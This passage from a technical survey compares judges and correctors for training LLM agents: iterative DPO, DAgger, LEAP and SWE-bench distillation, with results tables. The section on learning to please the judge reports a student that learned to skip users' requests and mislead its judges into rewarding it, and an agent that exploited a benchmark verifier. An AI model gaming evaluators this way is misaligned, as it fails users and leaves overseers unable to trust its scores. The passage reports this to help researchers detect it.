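The few cases where a trait grew under SFT were fragile. In one, optimism grew when the first dataset had 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had 26. None of ten repeats with different random seeds reproduced the growth. Each round of copying loses a little of the trait, and nothing in SFT pushes the model beyond what it copies.

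In every DPO cycle after the first, the chosen replies came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so training always pushed the model further in whatever direction it had already changed. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. The reference was always the model that started the cycle, so the experiment doesn't show whether resetting the weights or resetting the reference limited the amplification.

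This is close to a worst case, because no judge compared the replies and the newer one always counted as better. A good judge would start to reject flattery once it became excessive. The prompts were also single-turn requests for advice. Still, a judge that consistently favours long reasoning or extra searches could similarly push an agent in one direction. Restarting from the initial model limits this, but each round then has to teach that model everything again, using attempts from a student that behaves differently.

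GPT-4o-mini still judged the DPO models mostly coherent. In one example, however, the average sentence length collapsed by the fourth cycle. Simple measures like this can reveal a change that a judge's score misses.

### When there are few bad attempts left

Failures become rare as the student improves. If it succeeds 95% of the time, about 90% of pairs contain two successes. A judge that has to pick a winner will still label one of them as rejected, and DPO will then lower the probability of a successful attempt.

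*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop study, compared GRPO, DPO and a related method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), on multi-turn tasks in a grid world and a shared-control racing game. DPO and CPO could make the policy worse when the rejected examples were not valid negatives, and they had trouble recovering several different good ways to do a task. Adding an imitation term made GRPO more robust in some settings. In later rounds, it is therefore better to allow ties, drop pairs of equally good attempts and add harder tasks than to keep the number of pairs constant.

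### Learning to please the judge

Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the judge's score while true performance stalls or falls. To study it, researchers need a measure of true performance separate from the judge used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge to score replies from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training students with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the gold-standard judge scored the students' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

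Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Before using them in training, Liu and colleagues measured each one's agreement with the gold-standard judge, where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the students |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
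| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In nearly every case, the student ended up with close to the maximum score from its own training judge. A judge's agreement with the gold standard, measured in advance, did not predict the result. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed more often than the 4B reasoning judge, but its students did far worse. Neither larger judges without reasoning nor a KL penalty prevented the decline, though the larger judges delayed it. The pattern was the same for pairwise judges, where one without reasoning was right on 90.0% of comparisons and led to overoptimisation, while one with reasoning was right on 94.8% and led to high gold-standard scores.

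But those high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from a student trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to avoid doing what the user asked and to mislead the judge into rewarding it anyway. This strategy still worked on the gold-standard judge after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which comes from a different developer than the training judges, on a separate benchmark. There, the student beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, even though it had only 8 billion parameters.

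The gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A sudden improvement is a good reason to read the student's output. These were single-turn replies, and GRPO gave the students far more chances to find weaknesses in the judge than a few rounds of DPO would. Students that started from two other models also did less well on the separate benchmark, so the trick does not always carry over to new judges.

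Agents can also find such weaknesses. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone. They report that an agent exploited the first version of their automatic verifier during reinforcement learning, until they added another check.

### Warning signs

A developer can watch for most of these problems with a fixed set of tasks that the student attempts after every round:

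| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises but true success doesn't | Overoptimisation | Measure success with unit tests, the environment's final state or human labels |
| A second judge, from another model family, disagrees more and more with the first | The student is adapting to the first judge's tastes | Have people read the trajectories on which the judges disagree |
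| People reject trajectories that both judges like | A blind spot that the judges share | Read a random sample and the highest-scoring trajectories |
| Trajectories become steadily longer or shorter | A length bias in the judge, or a growing habit | Test the judge on pairs of similar length |
| The agent repeats actions, or all its attempts look alike | Collapse | Count repeated actions and distinct attempts per task |
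| More trajectories end without an answer | Longer searches, as with FinTrace's smaller student, or a reward for giving up | Rerun some tasks with a higher turn limit |
| Chosen trajectories become much less likely | Likelihood displacement, often with too high a learning rate | Sample new attempts, then try a lower learning rate or an imitation term |
| Each student beats the last but not the first | Cycling | Compare every round with the same early checkpoint |

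A second judge is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. Agreement is weaker evidence, as the results with GPT-4.1 show, so people need to read some trajectories in every round. If they read 100 chosen at random and don't find a particular fault, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3% of trajectories.

Collapse can show up early in the student's probabilities. *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) describes a small model trained with GRPO to control a simulated drone. The entropy of its choices, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.35 to 0.03. After about 60 of the 252 training steps, at least 99% of its sampled outputs began the same way. The final model repeated one action whatever the situation and never succeeded. The spread of rewards within each group also halved during training, leaving less to learn from.

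The developer should compare the log-probabilities of preferred trajectories with those under the original model to detect likelihood displacement over several rounds. If the latest student becomes the reference each time, every log-ratio starts again at zero. A fall of 2 in each of three rounds then looks like three small changes, but the total fall of 6 makes the trajectory about 400 times less likely. A gradual fall also accompanied real improvement in the mathematics agents, so the developer should inspect new attempts before concluding that training has gone wrong.

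### When to stop and what to keep

The judge's score can't decide when to stop, because it may keep rising after the student has started to get worse. A practical procedure is as follows:

1. Before the first round, set aside tasks for validation and others for a final test. Choose a measure of success for both that doesn't use the training judge.
2. After each round, save the student and run it on the validation tasks.
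3. Label a new sample of its trajectories by hand and test the judge on them again. The judge's accuracy on the first student's attempts may not hold for a student that has since learned from its verdicts.
4. Stop when true success no longer clearly improves, or when a warning sign turns out to be a real problem.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest true success on the validation tasks. If two are about equal, keep the earlier one, which has had less time to adapt to the judge.
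6. Measure the chosen checkpoint on the final test tasks. The best of several validation scores is probably a little lucky.

In Fu and Xue's experiment, this rule would select the student from round 3 when the labels were correct, and the student from round 2 when 10% or 30% of them were flipped. When half or more were flipped, it would select the model from before preference training.

Small validation sets make these decisions difficult. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the overall rates of two checkpoints have to differ by almost 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing results task by task can detect smaller differences. If the new student solves 15 tasks that the old one failed and fails 4 that the old one solved, the gain is only 5.5 points, but two equally good students would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

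Training can be worth continuing after a poor first round. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO still trailed one-off DPO after two rounds, but its score rose in every round and it overtook one-off DPO in the third. If true success has been flat or falling for two rounds, more training with the same judge is unlikely to help, and the developer should first fix the labels, the tasks or the reference policy.

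## Correcting the agent's actions instead of judging them

A judge chooses among existing attempts. If the student never clicks the correct option, "4 oz (pack of 2)", both attempts in every pair will end in a wrong purchase, and the judge's choice won't reveal the right click. With a corrector, the student gets the missing action and learns to predict it, as in behaviour cloning, but in states that its own attempts have reached.

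### DAgger

The standard method of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced along with their bounds on imitation error. It works as follows:

1. Train a first student on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Have the student attempt the tasks. In early rounds, the teacher may take some of the turns, so that the attempts don't all go wrong at once.
3. In every state these attempts reach, ask the teacher what it would do. On the student's turns, the answer is only a label, and the attempt continues with the action the student chose.
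4. Add the new states and labels to those from all earlier rounds, and fine-tune the student on everything.
5. Return to step 2.

After round $i$, the new student is

$$\pi_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{j=0}^{i} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_j,\; a^*\sim\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)}\left[-\log\pi(a^*\mid s)\right],$$

where $\pi^E$ is the teacher and $s\sim\pi_j$ means a state from round $j$'s attempts. Because each student has to fit the data from all rounds, its behaviour changes less and less from one round to the next. Over many rounds, the average error approaches that of the best single policy on the same states, so at least one of the students makes few mistakes in states it actually visits.

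For the failed bacon purchase, the labels might be:

| Turn | What the student did | What the teacher would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "bacon" | Search "gluten-free bacon 4 oz pack of 2" |
| 2 | Search "gluten-free bacon 4 oz" | Search "gluten-free bacon 4 oz pack of 2" |
| 3 | Open a listing that comes in several pack sizes | The same |
| 4 | Click "4 oz (pack of 1)" | Click "4 oz (pack of 2)" |
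| 5 | Buy | Click "4 oz (pack of 2)" |

The label for turn 5 shows the student how to undo a wrong selection before paying, a step that a clean demonstration would never contain.

A teacher for DAgger has to act well in states that the student's mistakes led to, including states the teacher would never have reached itself. The teacher also has to be realizable, which means that some policy available to the student can reproduce the teacher's choices using only what the student sees.

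Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use realizability to work out when a developer needs to query the teacher at all. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Condition | What the student needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | It can reproduce the teacher exactly | Enough demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | It can't, but the demonstrations cover every state it will reach | Demonstrations and a simulator |
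| Hard | It can't, and it reaches states the teacher never visits | The teacher's labels in those states |

In the middle regime, suppose the student visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the teacher. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, where $u$ is again the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. For a thirty-turn task with an error rate of 1%, $u=2$ and $C=5$, the bound is 3. Without the coverage assumption, it would be 9, and with DAgger it would be 0.6.

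Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on the common control benchmarks for imitation methods, so an easy benchmark may show no advantage for DAgger. Language model agents are probably not in the easy regime, because an agent's state includes everything it has written so far, and a demonstration will almost never contain the same text. This matters less if the model generalises well between similar histories.

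### Giving the corrector the answer

Correcting a student's mistakes is difficult, so Choudhury and Sodhi's method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), gives the teacher privileged information. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the teacher sees where the important objects are and a good sequence of actions. On InterCode Bash, a set of file-system tasks, it sees the correct command.

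The procedure follows DAgger, with GPT-4o as the teacher. After each round, GPT-4o rewrites the reasoning and the action at each turn of the student's failed attempts. Its prompt instructs it to use the privileged information without revealing it. In one example, the student looks for a mobile phone by opening drawers one after another. The privileged information includes the phone's location, desk 1. GPT-4o leaves this out of its correction and writes that checking the desks first is more efficient because phones are often on desks.

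| Agent | ALFWorld, new games | WebShop score | InterCode Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without privileged information | 65.7% | 58.4 | 71.3% |
| Student after behaviour cloning | 65.7% | 29.4 | 60.3% |
| Best student after corrections | 91.8% | 61.8 | 71.8% |

The student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the first two tasks and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion on the third. Most of the ALFWorld gain came in the first round, which raised the score to 91.0%. The score fell to 83.6% in the second round and rose to 91.8% in the third. On WebShop, the student's largest advantage over GPT-4o was in selecting product options, where it scored 42.4 and GPT-4o scored 22.1. The bacon example shows a mistake in selecting options. The students did better than GPT-4o working alone, but their teacher was GPT-4o with access to the answers.

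#### The performance bound

Privileged information makes the teacher better and also harder to imitate. Choudhury and Sodhi's bound contains both effects. In terms of total reward $J$, so that higher is better, at least one of the students from $N$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}J(\pi^E) - H\,(g+\gamma_N).$$

| Term | Meaning | Effect of more privileged information |
|---|---|---|
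| $J(\pi^E)/T$ | The teacher's average reward per turn | Rises |
| $H$ | The most that one action can change the later reward if the teacher acts from then on (the counterpart of $u$) | Falls, because the teacher recovers more easily |
| $g$ | The realizability gap | Rises |
| $\gamma_N$ | The average regret, meaning how far training still is from the best fit to the teacher's labels | None directly; it shrinks with more rounds |

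The realizability gap is the distance between what the teacher does and the closest the student could come to it:

$$g = \sup_{\pi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\big\lVert \pi^E(\cdot\mid z_t)-\pi^{\star}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $z_t$ is the hidden state, available only to the teacher, $s_t$ is the history, and $\pi^{\star}$ is the best policy that uses only the history. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences in probability over all actions, and the supremum is the worst case over policies that might have produced the states.

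Suppose the phone is equally likely to be on any of four desks. A teacher that goes straight to the right desk gives it a probability of 1, while the student can do no better than giving each desk 0.25. The distance is $0.75 + 3\times0.25 = 1.5$, out of a maximum of 2. A teacher that picks a desk at random has a distance of zero, but must check 2.5 desks on average.

Choudhury and Sodhi's theoretical compromise is a constrained teacher. It stays as close as possible to the fully informed teacher, but its KL divergence from the same teacher without privileged information can't exceed a limit $\delta$. The realizability gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$. The constrained teacher's probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the informed and uninformed teachers' probabilities, so it favours actions that look reasonable with or without the answer. A developer could approximate it by sampling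 corrections from both teachers and reweighting them, but this requires the teacher's probabilities. GPT-4o didn't provide them, so the instruction not to reveal the answer serves as a substitute.

#### How much should the corrector reveal?

To test the trade-off, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, from almost no use of the privileged information to open disclosure, and ran one round of training with each. From a starting point of 65.7% on new ALFWorld games, the results were:

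| Use of privileged information | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Least (level 1) | 73.1% |
| Moderate (level 3) | 91.0% |
| Most (level 5) | 5.2% |

At level 1, the corrections were easy to imitate but sometimes wrong. At level 5, they gave the right action but justified it with facts the student couldn't have known. A student that imitates such reasoning probably learns to state an object's location confidently even when it hasn't seen the object. That would explain why training on correct actions made the student much worse than it was before, so that it solved only about 7 of the 134 games.

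Before training, a developer can check whether another model, given only the history, can explain why the correction makes sense. If it can't, the student is unlikely to learn from the correction.

#### Can a model correct itself?

Choudhury and Sodhi also used the 8-billion-parameter student as its own teacher. They had it write the corrections with the privileged information in its prompt, then trained it to act without that information. Its success rate on new ALFWorld games rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, matching the best result with GPT-4o as the teacher. So on this task, the information mattered more than the teacher's general ability.

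The information was unusually helpful because it included a sequence of actions that would solve the game. The teacher might need to be a stronger model on a task where it has to work out the right action from a hint. The student also had to be competent to begin with. The same model solved 0.7% of the games before behaviour cloning, and Choudhury and Sodhi warn that a weak starting policy may never improve this way.

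### Imitation or preference training on corrections?

Choudhury and Sodhi compared imitating the corrections with using them as the chosen side of preference pairs, against the student's own actions. After one round on ALFWorld, the results were:

| Training on the corrections | Familiar games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 74.3% | 70.9% |
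| KTO | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| SFT | 96.4% | 91.0% |

The experiment compares ways of using corrections, and preference training did much worse. But no judge labelled the pairs, so the result doesn't show how well the student would have learned from a judge's ranking of its attempts.

The comparison of the losses is also uneven. SFT trained on the demonstrations and the corrections together, while DPO trained only on the new pairs, and SFT's learning rate was 60 times higher. The KTO run gave the rejected actions a weight of zero, which made it close to imitation. It used the same low learning rate as DPO but did far better, so the low learning rate can't be the whole reason for DPO's weak result.

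A likely reason is that DPO can lower its loss without making the chosen action more likely. Suppose the student opens a drawer 90% of the time and goes to the right desk 1% of the time. Cutting the probability of opening the drawer to 9% lowers the loss as much as raising the probability of going to the desk to 10%, even if the student examines a shelf instead. When the teacher has already written the right action, it makes sense to train the student directly to take it.

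#### Pairs at the expert's states

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, report much better results with similar pairs. They start from a set of expert trajectories and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on the expert trajectories, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At a state from an expert trajectory, have the student propose four actions.
3. Discard any that are invalid or amount to the same decision as the expert's. Of the rest, take the one the student finds most likely as the rejected action. The expert's action is the chosen one.
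4. Train on these pairs with DPO plus an imitation term on the expert's action, then sample new rejected actions from the updated student. Repeat for up to five rounds.

The environment never has to run, because each proposal stops after one action. As in LEAP, no judge compares the two actions. Chen and Yuille also rewrite each state and both actions in several formats, for example with renamed tools, so that the student learns the decision rather than the formatting.

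They tested the method on StableToolBench, which covers tool calls, on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, and on Mind2Web, which consists of recorded tasks on real websites. The results for a Qwen3.5 student with 9 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
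| SFT with the extra formats | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) | 92.5% | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

On StableToolBench, the extra formats accounted for most of the gain over SFT. On τ-bench, they added only two points, while the preference training added nearly eighteen. The method's small lead over GRPO on τ-bench is within the variation between runs, but each of its training steps took only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. ETO's τ-bench results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

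An experiment with a 2-billion-parameter student helps to reconcile these gains with LEAP's weak DPO result:

| Training | StableToolBench |
|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% |
| SFT with the extra formats | 83.4% |
| Agentic-DPO without the imitation term | 72.5% |
| Agentic-DPO without the extra formats | 88.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% |

Preference training did better than SFT on the same augmented data when it included the imitation term, but worse without it, as in LEAP. When Chen and Yuille instead removed the initial fine-tuning, accuracy fell to zero because the student no longer wrote valid tool calls. The two studies suggest that a contrast with the student's own mistake helps when added to imitation but is a poor substitute for it. However, the studies used different tasks, models and numbers of rounds, and LEAP had no run that combined DPO with an imitation term.

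LEAP and Agentic-DPO also differ in where their pairs come from. LEAP's corrections cover states that the student reached. Agentic-DPO uses only states in the expert's trajectories, so the student can learn which wrong click to avoid on a page the expert opened, but not how to recover after making it. Chen and Yuille name this as the method's main limitation. Agentic-DPO should suit tasks where the expert data already cover most of the important decisions.

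### When judging steps works better

Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, found a case in which a language model was much more useful as a judge than as a corrector. Their method has four steps:

1. A student trained by behaviour cloning attempts a set of tasks.
2. GPT-4 reads stretches of 20 steps and lists the ones that helped.
3. A small model with 770 million parameters, the language feedback model, learns to reproduce these labels.
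4. The student makes new attempts, the feedback model marks the productive steps, and the student fine-tunes on those steps together with the original demonstrations.

The student imitates only its own actions, so GPT-4 doesn't have to supply corrected ones. Unlike DPO, the procedure drops the steps that GPT-4 didn't list instead of using them as rejected examples.

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 write the next action at states the student had reached, with the same limit of 100,000 output tokens. In a version closer to DAgger, GPT-4 wrote actions for a batch of past steps, on exactly as many examples as it had judged. The tests were ALFWorld, the science experiments of ScienceWorld, and Touchdown, where the agent follows directions through photographs of New York streets:

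| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting by itself | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Then GPT-4's next actions | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Or DAgger with GPT-4 | 55.2% | 22.5% | 50.2% |
| Or steps judged productive | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |

The gain over cloning is small, between 1.3 and 2.2 points, but DAgger made the student worse everywhere. The feedback model also helped on new tasks. It marked productive steps in the student's attempts in the test environments, and training on those steps raised the student's success to 74.6%, 49.3% and 62.8%. This used no further calls to GPT-4 and no demonstrations from those environments, though the student did practise in them.

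LEAP's corrector worked well on ALFWorld, while Zhong and colleagues' corrector did harm. The main difference is the information each teacher was given. LEAP gave GPT-4o the object locations and a solution. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the student's view, and it completed just 3% of the tasks when it acted for itself. It was still good at recognising progress. In a hand check of ten excerpts from each environment, all 22 of the ALFWorld steps it listed were productive, as were 38 of 49 in ScienceWorld and 22 of 27 in Touchdown.

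The number of possible actions also matters, because a corrector has to find a good one among them, while a judge only has to say yes or no to the one the student took. The judge also sees the result of each step. As expected, corrections did the most damage in ScienceWorld, where a state offers about 1,900 actions on average, compared with about 30 in ALFWorld and about 2 in Touchdown.

The corrector may have been weaker than necessary. In the sample prompt, GPT-4 had to name its action without reasoning first. In Choudhury and Sodhi's tests, GPT-4o, a later model, wrote out its reasoning and solved 65.7% of ALFWorld games without privileged information. A current model would probably correct far better than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the result is better evidence about weak correctors than about correction in general.

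A weak judge has the same problem. When Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the hand check found that only 18 of the 56 ALFWorld steps it listed were productive. It tended to give credit for opening cupboards unrelated to the task. Training on its labels lowered the ALFWorld score to 56.0%, no better than training on GPT-4's actions.

### Corrections in software tasks

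Corrections are well suited to training software agents because the agents' attempts run for dozens of turns, an early mistake affects everything that follows, and unit tests can check the result.

#### Letting the teacher finish

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, have a student model start a task and a stronger model, the expert, finish it. The expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The software converts the history to the expert's usual format without indicating that another model wrote the first part. In one example, the student searches for a bug for 29 turns without finding it. The expert then locates the bug, writes a fix and tests it.

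Training uses only the expert's turns from attempts that pass the unit tests. This filtering is an advantage over DAgger, because unit tests can check a finished attempt but not a single corrected action. But the method loses DAgger's guarantee, because after the switch the states again come from the expert's actions.

The larger student was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, which had already trained on 2,000 trajectories from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score is the share of tasks solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests:

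| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| The same, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over behaviour cloning of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the larger one. The larger student solved 23 more of the 500 tasks than it did after behaviour cloning on 2,000 expert trajectories. This gap could be partly luck, but the smaller student showed the same pattern.

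The last two rows show that training data can hurt performance even when every trajectory in it passed its tests. Including the student's own turns removed nearly the whole gain. Repetitive attempts, in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in succession, made up less than 4% of the data but lowered the score by 3.6 points. Some tasks were easy enough that an agent stuck in a loop still solved them eventually, so a judge that considers only the outcome would approve these attempts too.

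#### Labelling every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, with the teacher chosen often in early rounds and less often later. Whoever acts, the teacher labels that state, and the student trains on the labels. In a second version, the student begins and the teacher finishes, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, but the teacher still labels every turn.

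The teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows results on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran in the experimental setup. On-policy distillation, one of the comparisons, has the student make whole attempts alone and uses the teacher's probabilities to score each token the student wrote.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
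| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixing turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With each student, DAgger solved 17 or 18 more tasks than distillation. The gap in success rate was larger early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% with distillation. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a weak student working alone soon reaching states it can't recover from, where the teacher's advice is of little use. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more attempts keep making progress. Distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

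Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to submit a solution. The 4-billion-parameter student submitted one for 52% of tasks before training and 98% after either SFT or DAgger, so DAgger's gain over SFT came from better solutions. GRPO did poorly, but it trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so this isn't a fair test of reinforcement learning.

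#### Checking the corrections

*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) filters individual corrections. The agent writes test programs for computer chip designs, and a simulator measures how much of the design each program exercises. The student model writes several drafts, and a teacher model revises the worst one. The simulator runs the revisions, and the best becomes training data if it improves coverage enough. Choosing the worst draft concentrates the resource-intensive simulator runs on states where the student needs help.

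A student model with 4 billion parameters reached a pass rate of 69.2%, 5.3 percentage points higher than its teacher's. The student could surpass its teacher because filtering left only the teacher's successful revisions for it to imitate. Once the student is good enough, it can also write revisions itself, and the simulator still selects which ones to imitate. The method requires a program that can score a single correction, which most agent tasks don't have.

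### Teachers that often fail

Researchers usually discard a teacher's failed attempts. If the teacher fails most of the time, this leaves the student with demonstrations of mostly easy tasks. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4's failures on WebShop, where it fully satisfied only 35.6% of requests. Many of these attempts included sensible steps that the student rarely took, such as going to the next page of results when nothing on the first page fitted, or returning to the search after opening an unsuitable product.

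To find the useful steps, the method restarts the student from several points along GPT-4's trajectory. Suppose the student always fails a request when it starts from the beginning, and GPT-4 opens the right bacon listing but then picks the wrong pack size. If the student succeeds when it starts on the listing page, GPT-4's steps up to that page must have been useful, and the student imitates them. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. The method then looks for a successful attempt that passes through the later point, which would show how to recover from the mistake.

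The student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | WebShop, requests satisfied | ScienceWorld, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all the expert's trajectories | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| SFT on successful ones only | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| ETO | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| Rejection sampling, six attempts per task | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Useful steps from failures as well | 58.4% | 68.5% |
| The same, with GPT-3.5's trajectories added | 62.0% | – |

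A teacher can be useful even if it usually fails and is weaker than the final student. GPT-3.5 satisfied only 23.2% of the requests by itself, yet adding its trajectories raised the student's score by 3.6 points. Imitating everything the teacher did was much worse than imitating selected steps. DAgger may have the same problem, because by default it trains on every label.

ETO is the closest method here to judge-labelled DPO, but it uses the environment's reward instead of a judge. It did worse than imitating the successful trajectories. In Song and colleagues' own WebShop experiment, however, ETO beat SFT by more than four points, so its value seems to depend on the data and the setup.

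Lan and colleagues' method needs an environment that can restart from any state, and six attempts per task in each round. It also works from the teacher's states, so the student practises recovering from GPT-4's mistakes rather than its own.

### Judge against corrector

These studies compare correction with many alternatives, but none of them includes DPO on whole attempts that a language model judge has ranked:

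| Study | Main comparisons | Preference training included |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and Sodhi | Behaviour cloning, prompted models | DPO and KTO on corrections |
| Chen and Yuille | SFT, GRPO | ETO, and their own pairs |
| Zhong and colleagues | Behaviour cloning, GPT-4's actions, DAgger | None |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Behaviour cloning, the student's own successes | None |
| Li and colleagues | SFT, GRPO, on-policy distillation | None |
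| Lan and colleagues | SFT, rejection sampling | ETO |

The choice therefore depends largely on what the available teacher can do. A corrector usually takes more compute per attempt, because it writes something for each turn it labels, but each answer can carry more information. Choosing one of ALFWorld's 30 actions conveys up to about 5 bits, and choosing one of ScienceWorld's 1,900 conveys up to about 11 bits. A wrong correction also does more harm than a wrong verdict, since the student learns to take an action it might never have tried.

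| | Judge | Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Recognising the better attempt or a productive step | Finding a good action in a state that the student's mistakes created, and justifying it from what the student can see |
| Access needed | The record of the attempt, and sometimes the environment's final state | The student's state at each turn, often with privileged information; a running environment if the teacher finishes the attempt |
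| Calls per trajectory | One on average, if each pair gets a verdict in both orders | One per corrected turn, so up to 5 for the failed bacon purchase and 40 for a 40-turn coding task |
| Signal per call | About one bit for the whole attempt, or one per step if it marks steps | A complete action, usually with reasoning |
| Ceiling | What the student can discover and the judge can recognise | What the student can reproduce of the informed teacher's behaviour; filtering by results can raise this |
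| Typical failure | A consistent bias that the student learns to exploit | Wrong actions, or right actions that depend on facts the student can't see |
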